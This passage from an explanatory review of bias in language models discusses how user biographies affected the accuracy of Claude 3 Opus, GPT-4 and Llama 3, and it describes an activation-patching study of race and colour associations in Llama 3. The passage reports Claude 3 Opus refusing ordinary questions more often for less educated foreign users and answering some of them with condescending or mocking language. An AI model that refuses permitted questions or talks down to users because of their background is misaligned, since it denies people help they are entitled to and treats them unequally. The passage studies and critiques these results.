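| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
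| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus did far worse for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama 3 8B did worse with every biography, and it did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Any extra text therefore seems to have disrupted its answers.

The effect of nationality also varied. In a separate test with biographies based on real doctoral students, Claude 3 Opus answered more of the misconception questions correctly for Chinese users than with no biography, and fewer for Iranian users. Averaged over three countries, it got 79.5 percent right for men and 77.4 percent for women. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B performed essentially the same across countries.

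Some of the errors were refusals. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer almost 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. It told one user that a question seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of the responses to less educated users that they checked by hand.

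However, several of these responses read as if the model were playing the user. One begins with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English" and then describes life "in my village". The prompt contained only the biography and the question, so Claude 3 Opus may have taken the biography as a role to play, as models did in the persona experiments. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. The less educated Texan introduces himself as Jimmy and says he "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes to whittle wood. The results show that these descriptions could make a leading model of 2024 less accurate, but they are weak evidence of how often this happened to real users.

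### Does post-training make models "blind" to race?

Post-training changes what models say about groups more than it changes their associations. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, propose a reason. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using statements and word-pairing tasks about "black" and "white":

| Response | Before post-training | After post-training | Expected from an unbiased model |
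|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that "black" goes with something bad | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the bad word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The bad words concerned negative traits, guilt and weapons. Sun and colleagues argue that in the pairing task, the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours, so it doesn't apply the caution it learned for questions about race. When they replaced the two words with typically Black and White first names, the post-trained model made the stereotypical pairing only 38.5 percent of the time.

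They looked for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. They took the activations for "black" or "white" from a pairing task and inserted them into a prompt that asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. Their "race blind score" is:

score = change in the probability of "color" − change in the probability of "race"

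The score was 0.188 for the post-trained model, a leaning towards colour, and −0.022 for the model before post-training. For first names, the post-trained model's score was −0.345, a clear leaning towards race.

If this blindness causes the biased pairings, making the model more aware of race should reduce them. Replacing the activations for the two words with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut the stereotypical pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Fine-tuning the model to read ambiguous uses of the words as references to race cut the pairings to 42.4 percent. Both methods worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning those layers also reduced biased answers to BBQ's direct questions about race from 46.5 to 26.4 percent.

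The interventions are good evidence that treating the words as colours contributes to the result. It is less certain that the rise from 64 to 91 percent reflects more racial bias. English has long linked white with innocence and black with guilt, and a model that reads the words as colours may just be following that symbolism. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. Post-training may also make a model sort words more consistently, which would exaggerate a slight leaning, as in GPT-4's word pairings.

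None of these tests concerns intelligence or skill. The proposed mechanism does fit the results for dialect, where training on human feedback made the adjectives GPT-3.5 linked to people explicitly identified as Black more favorable, but not those it linked to African American English. It also partly fits Fuentes and Mueller's comparison of models before and after post-training. Post-training mostly preserved the order of the groups' expertise scores, but it introduced the gap in reading level between high- and low-income users.

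This mechanism explains the results for gender less well. Bai and colleagues' word lists included "boy" and "girl", which are not ambiguous in the way "black" and "white" are, and GPT-4 still paired science with boys. A model can evidently recognise the group in a prompt and still apply the stereotype.
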